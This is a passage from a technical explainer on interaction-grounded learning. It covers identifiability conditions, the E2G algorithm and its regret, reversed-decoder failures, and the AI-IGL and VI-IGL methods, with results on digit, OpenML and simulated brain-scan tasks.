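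In an example with three actions, one of them right in each context, the reference policy chooses at random and the largest gap is 0.5. The best policy is always right and the worst is always wrong. The intended pair scores (1 − 0.33) × 0.5 = 0.33. The identifiability assumption requires this score to exceed V(π_bad), which is also 0.33, so the assumption fails. But the intended pair still scores higher than the reversed pair, which scores 0.33 × 0.5 = 0.17.

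Noisier feedback would lower both peaks by the same factor, so their order would not change. If the largest gap were 0.1, the scores would be about 0.07 and 0.03. The lead would be a fifth as large, so the learner would need roughly 25 times as many rounds to detect it.

The weaker condition also shows that "poor" is a relative term. Suppose 40% of the website's visitors like whatever they see, so that even the worst policy succeeds 40% of the time. If the best policy succeeds 90% of the time and the reference 60%, the intended pair has an advantage of 0.3 and the reversed pair only 0.2, so the learner finds the right direction even though the reference usually succeeds.

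The reverse can also happen. In the mirrored version of this website, the best policy succeeds 60% of the time, the reference 40% and the worst policy 10%. The reference now fails more often than it succeeds, but its success rate is closer to the best policy's than to the worst's, so the reversed pair scores higher with a perfect decoder, 0.3 to 0.2. Knowing that the reference succeeds less than half the time would distinguish this task from the original, but subtraction alone would still wrongly pick the reversed pair.

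In any mirrored pair, the weaker condition holds in one task and fails in the other, unless the peaks tie. The learner gets the same data in both tasks, so it cannot test the condition. Designers can sometimes tell from the structure of the task whether it holds, as when only one of ten labels can be right. They could instead restrict the decoders, for example by ruling out any that rate a frown above a smile. If every remaining decoder has a gap of zero or more, there is no reversed peak, and the reference only has to be worse than the best policy. But the designers would then have to know in advance what a smile means, which is part of what the learner was supposed to discover.

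## How are the policy and the reward found from data, and how well does it work?

The learner estimates the score of each pair of policy and decoder from a batch of recorded rounds and keeps the pair with the highest estimate. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* proves that this pair's policy is nearly as good as the best one if the batch is large enough. The proof assumes that a computer can find the highest estimate, which turned out to be the harder part in the experiments.

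### Scoring a pair from random rounds

Suppose the recorded rounds come from choosing among K actions uniformly at random, and that random choice is also the reference policy. One batch then supplies both halves of the subtraction. A round gets the importance weight Kπ(a | x) when it stands in for the learned policy and a weight of 1 when it stands for the reference, so the estimated score of a pair is

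(1/n) Σ [Kπ(aₖ | xₖ) − 1] · ψ(yₖ)

In the earlier importance-weighting example, the new policy's label matched the random one in about 100 of 1,000 rounds, and 80 of those rounds were successes. The bracket equals 9 in the matching rounds and −1 in the other 900, about 20 of which were successes. A correct decoder therefore gives the pair a score of (9 × 80 − 20) / 1,000 = 0.70, which is the policy's true advantage over guessing.

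This arithmetic makes the decoder a kind of classifier. For a fixed policy, the best decoder gives high outputs to reactions that are more common in the matching rounds than in the rest. The best policy for a fixed decoder would have chosen the recorded action wherever the decoder's output is high. The policy and the decoder thus supply each other's training labels, which are almost uninformative at the start.

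### What the theorem guarantees

Call the chosen policy π̂, and let ε be the statistical error, meaning the largest difference between the estimated and the exact score of any pair. The paper's first theorem covers learning from a fixed batch:

if ε < η/2, then V(π\*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2ε / Δψ\*

The left side of the inequality is the chosen policy's loss. A loss of 0.05 means five fewer successes per hundred rounds than the best available policy would achieve. On the right, the best decoder gap Δψ\* converts an error in the score into an error in the success rate. If the best decoder separates success from failure by only 0.5, an uncertainty of 0.04 in the score can hide a difference of 0.08 between two policies' success rates.

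The margin η comes from the identifiability assumption and appears only in the condition. If ε is larger than η/2, the theorem gives no guarantee, because the highest estimate might belong to a reversed pair.

The earlier discussion of the margin gives half of the proof, leaving two more steps. It showed that the chosen pair's exact score is within 2ε of the intended peak. When 2ε is less than η, that score is also higher than any reversed pair can reach, so the pair's policy must beat the reference and its decoder must have a positive gap.

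1. No available decoder has a gap above Δψ\*, so putting Δψ\* in place of the chosen decoder's gap can only raise the product. Hence (V(π̂) − V(π_bad)) × Δψ\* is also no more than 2ε below (V(π\*) − V(π_bad)) × Δψ\*.
2. The reference's value cancels from the two sides, and dividing by Δψ\* gives the bound.

Replacing the chosen decoder's gap is valid only because both factors are known to be positive.

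### How many rounds does it take?

Each term in the estimated score lies between −1 and K − 1, a range of width K. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, gives an ε of roughly K/√(2n), multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the number of pairs compared. Ignoring that factor, setting ε equal to η/2 gives n = 2K²/η².

In the digit task, a perfect policy with a perfect decoder scores 0.9, while no reversed pair can score above 0.1, so η can be as high as 0.8. With K = 10, the formula gives about 313 rounds. The table leaves out the slowly growing factor and assumes a perfect decoder.

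| Random rounds | Statistical error ε | Largest loss the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | No guarantee, since ε is above 0.4 |
| 313 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1,250 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 20,000 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

313 rounds are enough to determine the direction but little else. A policy with a loss of 0.80 would be right one time in five, only slightly better than guessing. Reducing the guaranteed loss to 0.10 takes 64 times as much data.

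If the learner compares 1,000 policies with 1,000 decoders and the designers want 95% confidence, the missing factor multiplies every number of rounds in the table by about 17. The first useful row then needs around 5,500 rounds instead of 313.

If noisy feedback lowers the best gap to 0.5, the intended peak in the digit task drops to 0.45 and η to 0.35, which raises the number of rounds required from 313 to about 1,630. Once the guarantee applies, it also allows twice the loss for the same statistical error.

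The K² in the formula overstates how many rounds are needed, though. *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) bounds the error of similar estimates through their variance, which is at most K because large weights are rare. With that argument, the required number of rounds would grow roughly in proportion to K. For ten digits, it would fall from 313 to about 130, and the reduction would be much larger with hundreds of actions.

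### The E2G algorithm

The actions in the batch are chosen at random, so most of them fail. A learner that has to act while it learns must therefore decide how long to keep choosing at random. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* gives an algorithm for this, called E2G, which works as follows when the reference policy chooses actions at random.

1. Warm-up. The learner picks actions at random for about 2K²/η² rounds, times the logarithmic factor, and records every context, action and feedback.
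2. Exploration. It takes one more random action and adds that round to the record.
3. Joint fitting. It searches for the policy and decoder with the highest estimated score on all the random rounds so far, using the weight Kπ(a | x) for the learned policy.
4. Exploitation. It follows the fitted policy for a stretch of rounds, then returns to step 2. The stretches get longer as the record of random rounds grows.

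The schedule comes from an older algorithm for ordinary contextual bandits, which Langford and Zhang designed with web advertising in mind (*The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*). A website can show the advertisement that has done best so far, or show a random one to learn about the others.

Langford and Zhang leave the exploitation rounds out of the record because these rounds are biased towards the actions the current policy already tends to choose. For example, if the policy always labels a certain picture "3", those rounds don't show what would have happened if it had chosen "5".

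The designers have to supply η because it sets the length of the warm-up. If they set it too high, the warm-up ends too early and the first few fits may choose a reversed pair. Later fits use more data and can correct the mistake, provided the search finds the highest estimate. In the digit task, the mistake would be only slightly worse than guessing. A policy that is always wrong loses 1.0 successes per round compared with a perfect one, while guessing loses 0.9.

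### Why regret grows as T^(2/3)

The exponent comes from a trade-off between losses during and after exploration, which is easiest to see when the number of rounds, T, is known in advance. If the learner explores for n rounds, it loses at most n successes in those rounds. Its policy is still imperfect afterward, with a loss per round that shrinks like 1/√n, so it loses about T/√n more successes in the remaining rounds, up to a constant factor. More exploration raises the first loss and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest when n is proportional to T^(2/3), which makes both losses proportional to T^(2/3) as well.

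E2G doesn't need to know T, because the growing stretches of exploitation keep the two kinds of loss in balance. After ℓ random rounds, the policy's loss per round is proportional to 1/√ℓ, so the learner can exploit for a number of rounds proportional to √ℓ before it has lost about as much as it would in one more exploration round. If the stretches were exactly √ℓ rounds long, 100 exploration rounds would come with about 670 rounds of exploitation, and 10,000 with about 667,000, so the share of random actions would fall from 13% to 1.5%. In the bandit setting, Langford and Zhang prove that a schedule of this kind loses at most three times as much as the best one for a known T, as measured by the same bound.

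E2G's total regret is the regret from the warm-up, which doesn't depend on the number of rounds T, plus a part that grows as T^(2/3). With eight times as many rounds, this second part is four times as large, so its average per round halves.

That rate is respectable but slow. An older bandit algorithm, Exp4, has regret that grows as √T, so it needs only four times as many rounds to halve the average regret. But the computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of policies, which rules it out for large sets of policies. Langford and Zhang also show that the regret of their own schedule can grow only as the logarithm of T when one policy beats all the others by a clear margin. Within interaction-grounded learning, the rate has not improved much since. The two algorithms that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024 for personal feedback also have regret bounds of order T^(2/3).

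### Why training often finds the reversed solution

Step 3 of E2G is to find the best of all pairs. With thousands of adjustable parameters, there are too many pairs to try, so the learner starts from random parameters and changes them in small steps, each in the direction that raises the estimated score fastest. The theorem doesn't cover this procedure, which can stop at any peak in the estimated score. In the digit experiments, it often stopped at the reversed peak.

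Part of the difficulty also arises in ordinary reinforcement learning. Policies usually assign each action a numerical preference and convert the preferences into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each preference and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The size of an update to an action's preference is then proportional to the action's current probability, so the preferences for rarely chosen actions hardly change. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) cites Mei and colleagues (2020) as finding that this makes training slow and sensitive to its starting point.

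A small example in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) illustrates how sensitive policy gradient training can be to the starting policy. Two runs began with policies that chose the same one of three actions 94% of the time. The other two actions had probabilities of 5% and 1% in the first run, and 1% and 5% in the second. After 100 updates, the first run was already close to the best policy. In the second, the probability of the best action fell before it rose.

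The remedy there is to start with equal probabilities for all K actions, which keeps the loss after t updates to at most 5K²/t. But that result assumes fixed rewards. Also, in interaction-grounded learning, the usual reference policy already gives every action equal probability. A learner that starts there has no advantage over the reference, so every decoder scores zero and the data can't be used to choose between them. The policy is still updated, in a direction that depends on the sign of the decoder's gap, but at the start that sign is random because the parameters are.

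Suppose the untrained decoder averages 0.52 on pictures of a "1" and 0.49 on pictures of a "0". The gap is +0.03, so the policy moves towards success. If the averages are swapped, the gap is −0.03 and the policy moves towards failure. Once the policy has fallen slightly below the reference, widening the negative gap raises the score, and the wider gap pushes the policy down faster. If positive and negative gaps are equally likely at the start, about half of all runs will start by moving towards failure. This reasoning follows from the product formula and ignores chance errors in the data, but it fits the experimental results. Hu and colleagues, whose method also varied a great deal between runs, suspect the same two causes, which are training several networks at once and the starting parameters.

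### Restarting and flipping

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* uses two remedies. One is to repeat the training from new random parameters until the score passes a threshold. This takes more computing time but no further interaction, since every run can use the same recorded rounds. If half of all runs succeed, at least one of five will succeed about 97% of the time.

A useful threshold is higher than any reversed pair could reach and lower than a good pair should reach. In the digit task, the threshold must be above 0.10, the most a reversed pair can reach apart from chance error, and the designers must also expect that some pair can do clearly better than that. At a threshold of 0.9, linear models would probably never pass, and the restarts would never end.

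The other remedy is a corrector, applied to the decoder after training. The learner computes the decoder's average output on the random rounds. If the average is above one half, the decoder is labelling most random actions as successes, so the corrector replaces ψ with 1 − ψ. For example, an exactly reversed digit decoder averages 0.9 on random guesses, and flipping it lowers the average to 0.1. The policy then needs more training, because it was trained to choose actions that fail. Holding the decoder fixed during this training is safer, since a policy that is still below the reference would push the gap back towards negative values.

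| | Restarting | Flipping the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner checks | The pair's estimated score | The decoder's average output on random actions |
| What the designers must know | An upper limit on the reference's success rate, and roughly what a good pair can score | That random actions succeed less than half the time |
| When it goes wrong | The reversed peak is the higher one | The decoder is too lenient towards failure |

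The score and the corrector can disagree. On the website described earlier where the best policy succeeds 60% of the time, random choice 40% and the worst policy 10%, the reversed pair has the higher score. More restarts would only make the learner more likely to find that pair. The corrector would detect the error, because the reversed decoder counts 60% of random recommendations as successes.

The corrector can flip a decoder that was already pointing the right way. For example, a very polite user might nod 90% of the time after a success and 60% of the time after a failure, and otherwise do nothing. The decoder with the largest gap outputs 1 for a nod and 0 otherwise. If random actions succeed 10% of the time, its average output on them is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.63, so the rule wrongly flips it. The rule is safe only if the decoder is reasonably accurate as well as correctly directed.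 The 2022 method of Xie and colleagues applies the same rule to each action separately, and their proof avoids this problem by assuming a perfect decoder is available. Even then, they can guarantee the right direction only after enough data.

### Results on handwritten digits

The main experiment used the original digit task with 60,000 training examples. The policies and decoders were linear models, which add up weighted pixel values. Xie and colleagues averaged the results over 16 runs and compared them with two learners that received more information.

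| Learner | What it receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | The correct label of every picture | 90.62% |
| Contextual bandit | The true reward of the label it chose | 85.58% |
| Interaction-grounded | A feedback picture of unknown meaning | 82.21% |

Linear models are weak by modern standards, so the supervised accuracy is the fair upper limit here. Most of the shortfall, about five percentage points, comes from having only bandit information. Random guessing picks the right label in only about 6,000 of 60,000 rounds, and in the other rounds the learner finds out just one digit that the picture is not. Not knowing what the feedback means lowers accuracy by another 3.4 points.

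The second drop in performance, from going without a reward, is small, which is good evidence that the objective can work. Hu and colleagues report the same average for E2G over 16 runs, 82.2%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so the drop is smaller than the usual variation between runs. Anyone using the method on a real device would get a single run, which might be noticeably worse than the average.

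When the learner had to act while learning, it began with 4,000 rounds of random guessing. This is nearly thirteen times the 313 rounds from the simple formula, but close to the 5,500 obtained by adding a plausible logarithmic factor. About 3,600 of those guesses would have been wrong. This is harmless for a simulated digit reader, but a person wearing a prosthetic arm would have to experience thousands of mostly mistaken movements before the arm began to improve.

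The theorem doesn't explain the accuracy. A linear policy for pictures of 28 by 28 pixels has 7,840 weights. A rough calculation that uses this number in place of the logarithmic factor gives a statistical error of about 2.5 after 60,000 rounds. Scores can't exceed 1, so a bound of 2.5 guarantees nothing. The learner did far better than the theorem guarantees, as is common in machine learning, so confidence in the method has to rest on experiments.

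Those experiments also suggest that the main weakness is in training. When Hu and colleagues replaced a tenth of the feedback pictures with handwritten letters, "t" after a success and "f" after a failure, E2G's accuracy fell to 25.0%. Full conditional independence still holds with these letters, and a decoder that read the digits correctly and treated all letters alike would still have a gap of 0.9. The right pair's exact score would therefore still have been clearly the highest, so the likelier explanation is that training failed to find that pair.

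### Could the learner sort the reactions first?

Clustering the feedback first and then running an ordinary bandit algorithm looks more attractive given how troublesome joint training is. It might well have worked in the digit experiment. Under random guessing, about nine in ten feedback pictures are a "0", so a designer who knows that guessing usually fails could treat the rarer cluster as success. The 82.21% result is therefore not evidence that joint learning beats clustering.

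The argument against clustering is a proof about the ten versions of the digit task described earlier, where a picture of the digit i marks success in version i. Random guessing produces the same mixture of pictures in every version, because the 90% of guesses that are wrong spread evenly over the other nine digits. A method that looks only at the pictures therefore ends up with one decoder for all ten. (If the method makes random choices, the same argument applies to its average decoder.) Let s₀ to s₉ be that decoder's average outputs on pictures of each digit, and S their sum. The decoder gap in version i is the output on digit i minus the average output on the other nine:

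Δᵢ = sᵢ − (S − sᵢ)/9 = (10sᵢ − S)/9

For any decoder, the ten gaps add up to (10S − 10S)/9 = 0. So either all ten are zero and the decoder is useless in every version, or at least one is negative.

For a decoder that outputs 1 for some digits and 0 for the rest, the pattern depends only on how many digits count as success.

| Digits read as success | Versions with a positive gap | Versions with a negative gap |
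|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 version, gap 1.00 | 9 versions, gap −0.11 |
| 3 | 3 versions, gap 0.78 | 7 versions, gap −0.33 |
| 5 | 5 versions, gap 0.56 | 5 versions, gap −0.56 |
| 9 | 9 versions, gap 0.11 | 1 version, gap −1.00 |

With the decoder fixed, the policy's decoded value is m₀ + V(π) · Δψ, so any negative gap Δψ, however small, gives the worst policy the highest decoded value. Given enough data, the bandit algorithm will learn to name every digit wrongly, with a true value of 0 where 1 was possible. It just takes longer when the gap is only slightly negative.

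The decoder in the last row fails in only one of the ten versions, but its gap in the other nine is so small that learning would be very slow. It also counts 90% of random guesses as successes, and the corrector would flip it into a decoder that accepts a single digit, which is right in only one version.

Joint learning can escape this problem because it also uses the contexts and actions. In version 3, for example, moving from random guessing to a policy that names 80% of digits correctly raises the share of "3" pictures from 10% to 80% and lowers the share of each other digit to about 2%. In version 7, the same policy makes "7" the most common reaction. The decoder that accepts only the right digit scores 0.70, whereas a reversed pair can score at most 0.10. The learner can recover the changed proportions from the random rounds by importance weighting, without deploying the policy.

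The proof covers only methods that choose a decoder from the feedback alone. It does not rule out fitting the decoder first and the policy afterwards, as long as the first stage also uses the context and the action. Most later work takes this approach. Xie and colleagues fit decoders by comparing the feedback with predictions made from the context, and in both 2024 and 2026 Zhang and colleagues fit theirs by predicting the action from the context and the feedback. Once the decoder is fixed, the reward function no longer changes with every update, and standard bandit algorithms can be used to learn the policy.

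## What happens when the feedback also reveals the action?

Suppose a person in a brain scanner thinks of a digit, and a program guesses the digit and shows its guess on a screen. The next scan records the person's response to seeing the displayed digit as well as their judgment of whether it is right. If the program shows an "8", the recording will contain traces of an "8" whether or not the person was thinking of one. The feedback therefore depends on the action as well as on the latent reward, so full conditional independence fails.

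This example comes from the 2022 paper by Xie and colleagues, which also describes an eye tracker that helps a paralysed person type. When the tracker adjusts its calibration, the person's gaze responds both to the adjustment and to whether the right key was typed. The prosthetic arm has the same problem, because the brain's response to a movement may well contain information about the movement itself.

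### Why the best policy can score zero

In their counterexample to the original objective, contexts and actions are both numbers from 1 to 10. All ten contexts are equally common, and the right action is the number that equals the context. The feedback is

y = (a + R(x, a)) mod 10

where R(x, a) is 1 for the right action and 0 for any other, and "mod 10" keeps only the last digit. After action 3, the learner sees a 4 if it was right and a 3 if it was wrong. After action 4, it sees a 5 or a 4. So a feedback of 4 means success after one action and failure after another.

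The reference policy chooses at random. The table shows how often three policies produce each value of the feedback.

| Policy | True value | y = 1 | y = 2 | Each other value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Random choice (the reference) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Always chooses action 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

The perfect policy and the reference produce the same mixture of feedback. Any decoder that reads only y therefore gives them the same average, so the perfect policy scores 0 with every such decoder.

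The policy that always chooses action 1 is no better than guessing, but it usually produces a 1. With a decoder that outputs 1 for y = 1 and 0 for everything else, its decoded value is 0.9 and the reference's is 0.1, so the pair scores 0.8. No other pair in this task scores higher. (The paper gives a score of 0.9 for the same policy with a decoder that accepts only y = 2, and the version that Xie and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference repeats the figure. The calculation there treats action 1 as if it always succeeded. In fact that pair scores 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. The conclusion still holds, because 0.8 is also more than 0.)

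The product formula fails here because its third step requires a decoder's average output after a failure to be the same for every action. The decoder that accepts y = 1 outputs 1 after a failure with action 1 and 0 after a failure with action 2. It detects action 1, so the objective gives a high score to any policy that takes action 1 more often than the reference policy does.

Telling the decoder which action the learner took isn't enough to fix the objective. The decoder could then determine the reward perfectly by checking whether y is one more than a, and the perfect policy would score 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. But a decoder that ignores y and outputs 1 whenever the action is 1 would also score 0.9 when paired with the policy that always chooses action 1. A policy that is right 95% of the time would score only 0.85 with the perfect decoder, less than this useless pair.

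### Comparing rounds that share an action

If the learner looks only at rounds in which it chose action 3, the action doesn't vary, so differences in the feedback can't come from the action. Xie and colleagues use this idea in their method, AI-IGL ("action-inclusive" interaction-grounded learning). It replaces full conditional independence with context conditional independence, which lets the feedback depend on the action in any way. The feedback must only carry no further information about the context once the action and the latent reward are fixed (P(y | x, a, r) = P(y | a, r)).

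When the action is fixed, its chance of success depends only on the context. For example, action 3 succeeds in context 3 and fails in the others. A reward predictor f(x, a) estimates the unobserved reward from the context, before the feedback arrives, and a decoder ψ(y, a) estimates it from the feedback afterwards. Under the new assumption, the context and feedback in rounds with the same action are related only through the reward, so if the two estimates are correlated, both must be correlated with the reward.

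Asking the two functions to agree is not enough, because they agree perfectly if both always output 0. The trivial reward has come back in another form. AI-IGL removes it by a comparison with shuffled rounds, in which the learner pairs each context with the feedback from some other round that had the same action. For each action, it looks for a predictor and a decoder that agree on the real pairs and disagree on the shuffled ones, by minimising

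L = E_real[(f − ψ)²] − E_shuffled[(f − ψ)²]

A constant pair agrees equally well on both, so its loss is 0.

The loss is a covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. For the rounds with a given action, let ρ be the share that succeeded. Let f₁ and f₀ be the predictor's average outputs after success and failure, and let ψ₁ and ψ₀ be the same averages for the decoder.

1. Each square expands to f² − 2fψ + ψ². Shuffling changes which context goes with which feedback, but not the contexts or the feedback themselves, so the averages of f² and ψ² cancel. This leaves L = −2(E_real[fψ] − E_shuffled[fψ]).
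2. In the shuffled rounds, the context and the feedback are independent, so the average of fψ is E[f] · E[ψ]. The difference in brackets is then the covariance of f and ψ, and minimising L maximises it.
3. Under context conditional independence, the context and the feedback are also unrelated within the successes, and again within the failures. Hence E_real[fψ] = ρ · f₁ψ₁ + (1 − ρ) · f₀ψ₀.
4. Since E[f] = ρf₁ + (1 − ρ)f₀, and likewise for ψ, subtracting the product of the two averages gives Cov(f, ψ) = ρ(1 − ρ) × (f₁ − f₀) × (ψ₁ − ψ₀).

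This has the same form as the original objective, with the predictor's gap replacing the policy's advantage over the reference. If either function is constant, its gap is zero and so is the covariance. The covariance is largest when both gaps are as wide as possible, which is what the learner needs from a decoder.

In the ten-number task, suppose the action is 3, the predictor is perfect (1 for context 3, otherwise 0) and the decoder is perfect (1 for y = 4, otherwise 0). They always agree on real pairs. On shuffled pairs, each independently outputs 1 a tenth of the time, so they disagree 18% of the time. The loss is therefore −0.18 and the covariance is 0.09. A decoder that only recognises the action, which did best under the original objective, gives the same output in every round where the action is 3, so its loss and covariance are both 0.

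Anyone implementing the method should be careful with the estimate printed in the algorithm, which averages over all rounds and counts those with other actions as zeros, instead of averaging over only the rounds with the chosen action. With ten equally frequent actions, two constant functions that output 1 would then score 0.1 − 0.1² = 0.09, well above the perfect pair in the example, which would score 0.01 − 0.01² = 0.0099. The proofs use the true covariance, so this doesn't affect the theory.

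### Fixing the direction for each action

The learner can't tell from the covariance which of the two outcomes is success. If it replaces f with 1 − f and ψ with 1 − ψ, both gaps change sign and their product stays the same. In the example, the reversed pair also reaches 0.09. The mirrored environments described earlier show that the learner needs some outside knowledge to identify success.

For each action, AI-IGL therefore needs a reference policy (the paper's "baseline policy") whose success rate with that action is known to be below one half. The learner averages the decoder's output over the recorded rounds with that action, giving more weight to rounds in which the reference policy would have been more likely to choose it. The corrector described earlier then reverses the decoder if this average is above one half.

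If the reference is known to be good, the rule is reversed, and the learner should keep whichever of the decoder and its reverse averages more than one half. For example, if an action succeeds 70% of the time under the reference, a perfect decoder averages 0.7 on those rounds and its reverse averages 0.3. The printed algorithm covers only poor references, but Xie and colleagues note that changing this step would handle good ones. Different actions can also have different references. If an action succeeds exactly half the time overall, the learner can't tell the decoder from its reverse by choosing at random, but it can by using a policy that takes the action only in contexts where it is known to fail.

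Each action needs its own check because the learner fits each decoder separately, and any of them may be reversed. Suppose nine of the ten decoders are right but the one for action 3 is reversed. On random rounds, the nine average 0.1 and the reversed one averages 0.9, so the overall average is 0.18, and a single check of that average would miss the error. But the reversed decoder would indicate success whenever action 3 failed. In the nine contexts out of ten where action 3 is wrong, a learner relying on this decoder would have no reason to prefer the right action.

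Once every decoder is oriented correctly, the learner replaces the feedback in each recorded round with the decoded reward. An ordinary contextual-bandit algorithm then finds the policy.

### What the guarantee assumes

Besides context conditional independence and a suitable reference for each action, the proof has two requirements.

The first assumption is that the learner can represent a perfect decoder for every action, with a gap of exactly 1. The reward may still be partly random, because the decoder only has to identify what happened in each round. Perfect decoding is a strong assumption for noisy brain signals, and relaxing it causes a problem that the original method does not have. Suppose the decoder for one action averages 0.9 after success and 0.2 after failure, while another action's decoder averages 0.6 and 0.4. If the first action succeeds 80% of the time in some context and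 the second always succeeds, their decoded rewards are 0.76 and 0.60. The bandit algorithm would choose the first action, even though it succeeds less often. A single decoder shared by all actions can't distort the comparison this way when full conditional independence holds.

The other requirement is that the context helps predict whether each action will succeed. In the paper, Δ_F is the size of the predictor's gap. If an action is equally likely to succeed in every context, this gap is zero, and so is the covariance for every decoder. Both are also zero for an action that never succeeds, because ρ is then zero.

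The theorem says that the learned policy's loss is at most of the order of

(1/Δ_F) × √(K³d / n)

plus the error of the bandit algorithm. Here n is the number of random rounds, K is the number of actions, and d grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors and decoders under comparison. As with the original method, the guarantee begins only once there are enough rounds to get the direction right. When the reference chooses at random, that takes a number of rounds proportional to K³d / (ηΔ_F)², where η is now the distance of the reference's success rate from one half.

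The required data grows as K³, where K is the number of actions, so doubling the number of actions multiplies the required data by eight. One factor of K arises because each action appears in only 1/K of the rounds. The other two arise because each action rarely succeeds, which makes the covariance small. If the predictors and decoders for different actions share no parameters, the bound on the error shrinks by a factor of √K, or about three for ten actions.

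The proof also relies on each action being right in exactly 1/K of the contexts, which the stated assumptions don't require. If one of ten labels is right only 1% of the time, the largest possible covariance for that label is 0.0099 instead of 0.09. By the same argument, the learner would need more than 80 times as many rounds to decode it.

### Results on public datasets

Xie and colleagues tested the method on classification datasets from OpenML, a public collection, treating each label as an action. They used 271 datasets in which there were at least three labels and no label covered more than half of the examples, so that random guessing could serve as a poor reference for every action. The feedback was the pair (a, r), but the learner was not told that the second number was the reward. All methods used linear models, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

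| | All 271 datasets | The 83 with at least 70,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual bandit, given the true reward | 57.98% | 58.41% |
| AI-IGL | 35.74% | 50.11% |
| Always choosing the most common label | 25.28% | 22.57% |
| Original method | 15.65% | 11.91% |

The original method did worse than a policy that always gives the same answer. AI-IGL did much better, but mostly on the large datasets. Subtracting these from the overall averages gives AI-IGL an accuracy of about 29% on the 188 smaller datasets, compared with 26% for always choosing the most common label and 58% for the bandit. So AI-IGL learned very little on small datasets, as expected from the K³ in the theorem.

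Individual datasets show the same pattern. On a dataset with a million examples and ten labels, AI-IGL reached 92.96%, close to the bandit's 93.85%. On one with 150 examples and three labels, it reached only 37.67%, compared with the bandit's 89.00%.

A large dataset isn't always enough. On another dataset with a million examples and five labels, the bandit was right 29.89% of the time, no better than always giving the most common label, and AI-IGL was right only 12.02% of the time, well below random guessing. The likely reason is that the contexts in this dataset are almost useless for predicting the right label, at least with a linear model. The predictor then has nothing to predict, and the decoder that maximises the covariance is close to arbitrary.

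In one version of the digit task, the learner made a guess a and then saw a picture of the handwritten digit (a + 6r − 3) mod 10 as feedback. A picture of a "5" meant success if the guess was 2 and failure if it was 8. AI-IGL reached 83.63%, compared with 87.64% for the bandit and 9.18% for the original method. When the feedback showed only the reward, as in the original digit task, AI-IGL and the original method tied at about 86%, so allowing for the action did not hurt performance when the feedback did not contain it.

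### Results on simulated brain scans

The experiment closest to the opening example simulated functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through the oxygen level of the blood, using software that builds on recordings from real people. In each of 666 trials, a simulated person imagined a 7, an 8 or a 9, the program displayed its guess, and the person saw and judged it. Each signal consisted of 64 numbers, one for each small cube of tissue in a block of the parietal cortex, a region involved in processing numbers and noticing mismatches. The context was the signal from imagining the digit, and the feedback was a weighted average of the signals from seeing the guess and from judging it.

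| Noise in the feedback | AI-IGL | Original method |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.10% | 32.60% |
| 5% | 76.60% | 33.75% |
| 10% | 64.25% | 33.33% |

With three digits, the original method did no better than guessing, which is right 33% of the time, at any level of noise. AI-IGL clearly separated the judgement from the perception in only 666 trials, far fewer than the theorem would suggest. But its accuracy fell by 25 points as the noise rose to 10%, and it varied a great deal between runs. Xie and colleagues report standard errors of about four points over 20 runs, so single runs typically differed from the average by 16 to 19 points.

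The simulation also guaranteed context conditional independence, the assumption that the method depends on. The feedback combined only the displayed digit and the judgement, so it contained no information about the imagined digit. A real person would probably still have that digit in mind while judging the guess, and if the scan showed it, the assumption would fail. Zhang and colleagues cite this restriction in arguing for their own method, which allows the feedback to vary with the context.

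### Choosing a decoder by the information it carries

Hu and colleagues took a different approach in 2024. They keep full conditional independence as the assumption but use it as a training target, in the hope that the decoder will then cope with feedback that violates it occasionally. Their method, VI-IGL (for "variational information-based"), chooses the decoder that minimises

I(Y; X, A | R_ψ) − β · I(X, A; R_ψ)

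Capital letters are random variables for the context, action and feedback, I is mutual information, and R_ψ is a decoded reward of 0 or 1, drawn with the probability that the decoder outputs. The first term measures how much the feedback still reveals about the context and action once the decoded reward is known. It is zero for the true reward under full conditional independence. The second term, whose weight β the designers choose, favours decoded rewards that depend on the context and action over ones that reflect noise in the feedback.

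In the digit task with random guessing, the reward is 1 only a tenth of the time, so it carries 0.47 bits of information. A constant decoder explains none of this information, so the first term stays at 0.47 and the second is zero. A perfect decoder brings the first term to zero and raises the information in the second to 0.47. With β = 10, the constant decoder scores 0.47 and the perfect one scores −4.7, where lower is better. A decoder that swaps the perfect decoder's 0s and 1s also scores −4.7, so the method needs a poor data-gathering policy to determine which of the two is correct.

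For decoders that see only the feedback, the two terms measure the same thing. Such a decoder can learn about the context and action only through y, so the information in y splits exactly into the part that the decoded reward keeps and the part that it leaves behind:

I(X, A; Y) = I(X, A; R_ψ) + I(Y; X, A | R_ψ)

The left side doesn't depend on the decoder, so for any β, minimising the objective means finding the two-way sorting of the feedback that reveals the most about the context and action. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues prove that if some feedback-only decoder brings the first term to zero, only decoders that do so are optimal, for any β.

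For decoders that also see the context and action, the proof shows only that the first term is at most β × (1 − I(Y; R)) bits, where R is the true reward. In the digit task with β = 10, this limit is about 5.3 bits. The first term can't exceed 1.5 bits in that task anyway, so the limit doesn't rule out any value it could take.

### Training three networks at once

Mutual information is hard to compute for images. VI-IGL estimates it by comparing real rounds with shuffled ones, much as AI-IGL does. The mutual information between two quantities measures how far their real joint distribution P differs from the distribution Q that would result from shuffling them. For any function T,

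E_P[T] − E_Q[e^T] + 1

is at most this mutual information, and the best possible T reaches it exactly. A neural network can therefore estimate the information by learning to give high outputs to real combinations and low outputs to shuffled ones. The paper leaves out the constant 1, which has no effect on the choice of decoder.

The objective has two information terms, so it needs two such networks. The network G estimates the first and T the second, which gives

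min over ψ, max over G, min over T of { E[G] − E_shuffled[e^G] − β(E[T] − E_shuffled[e^T]) }

The training repeats the following steps.

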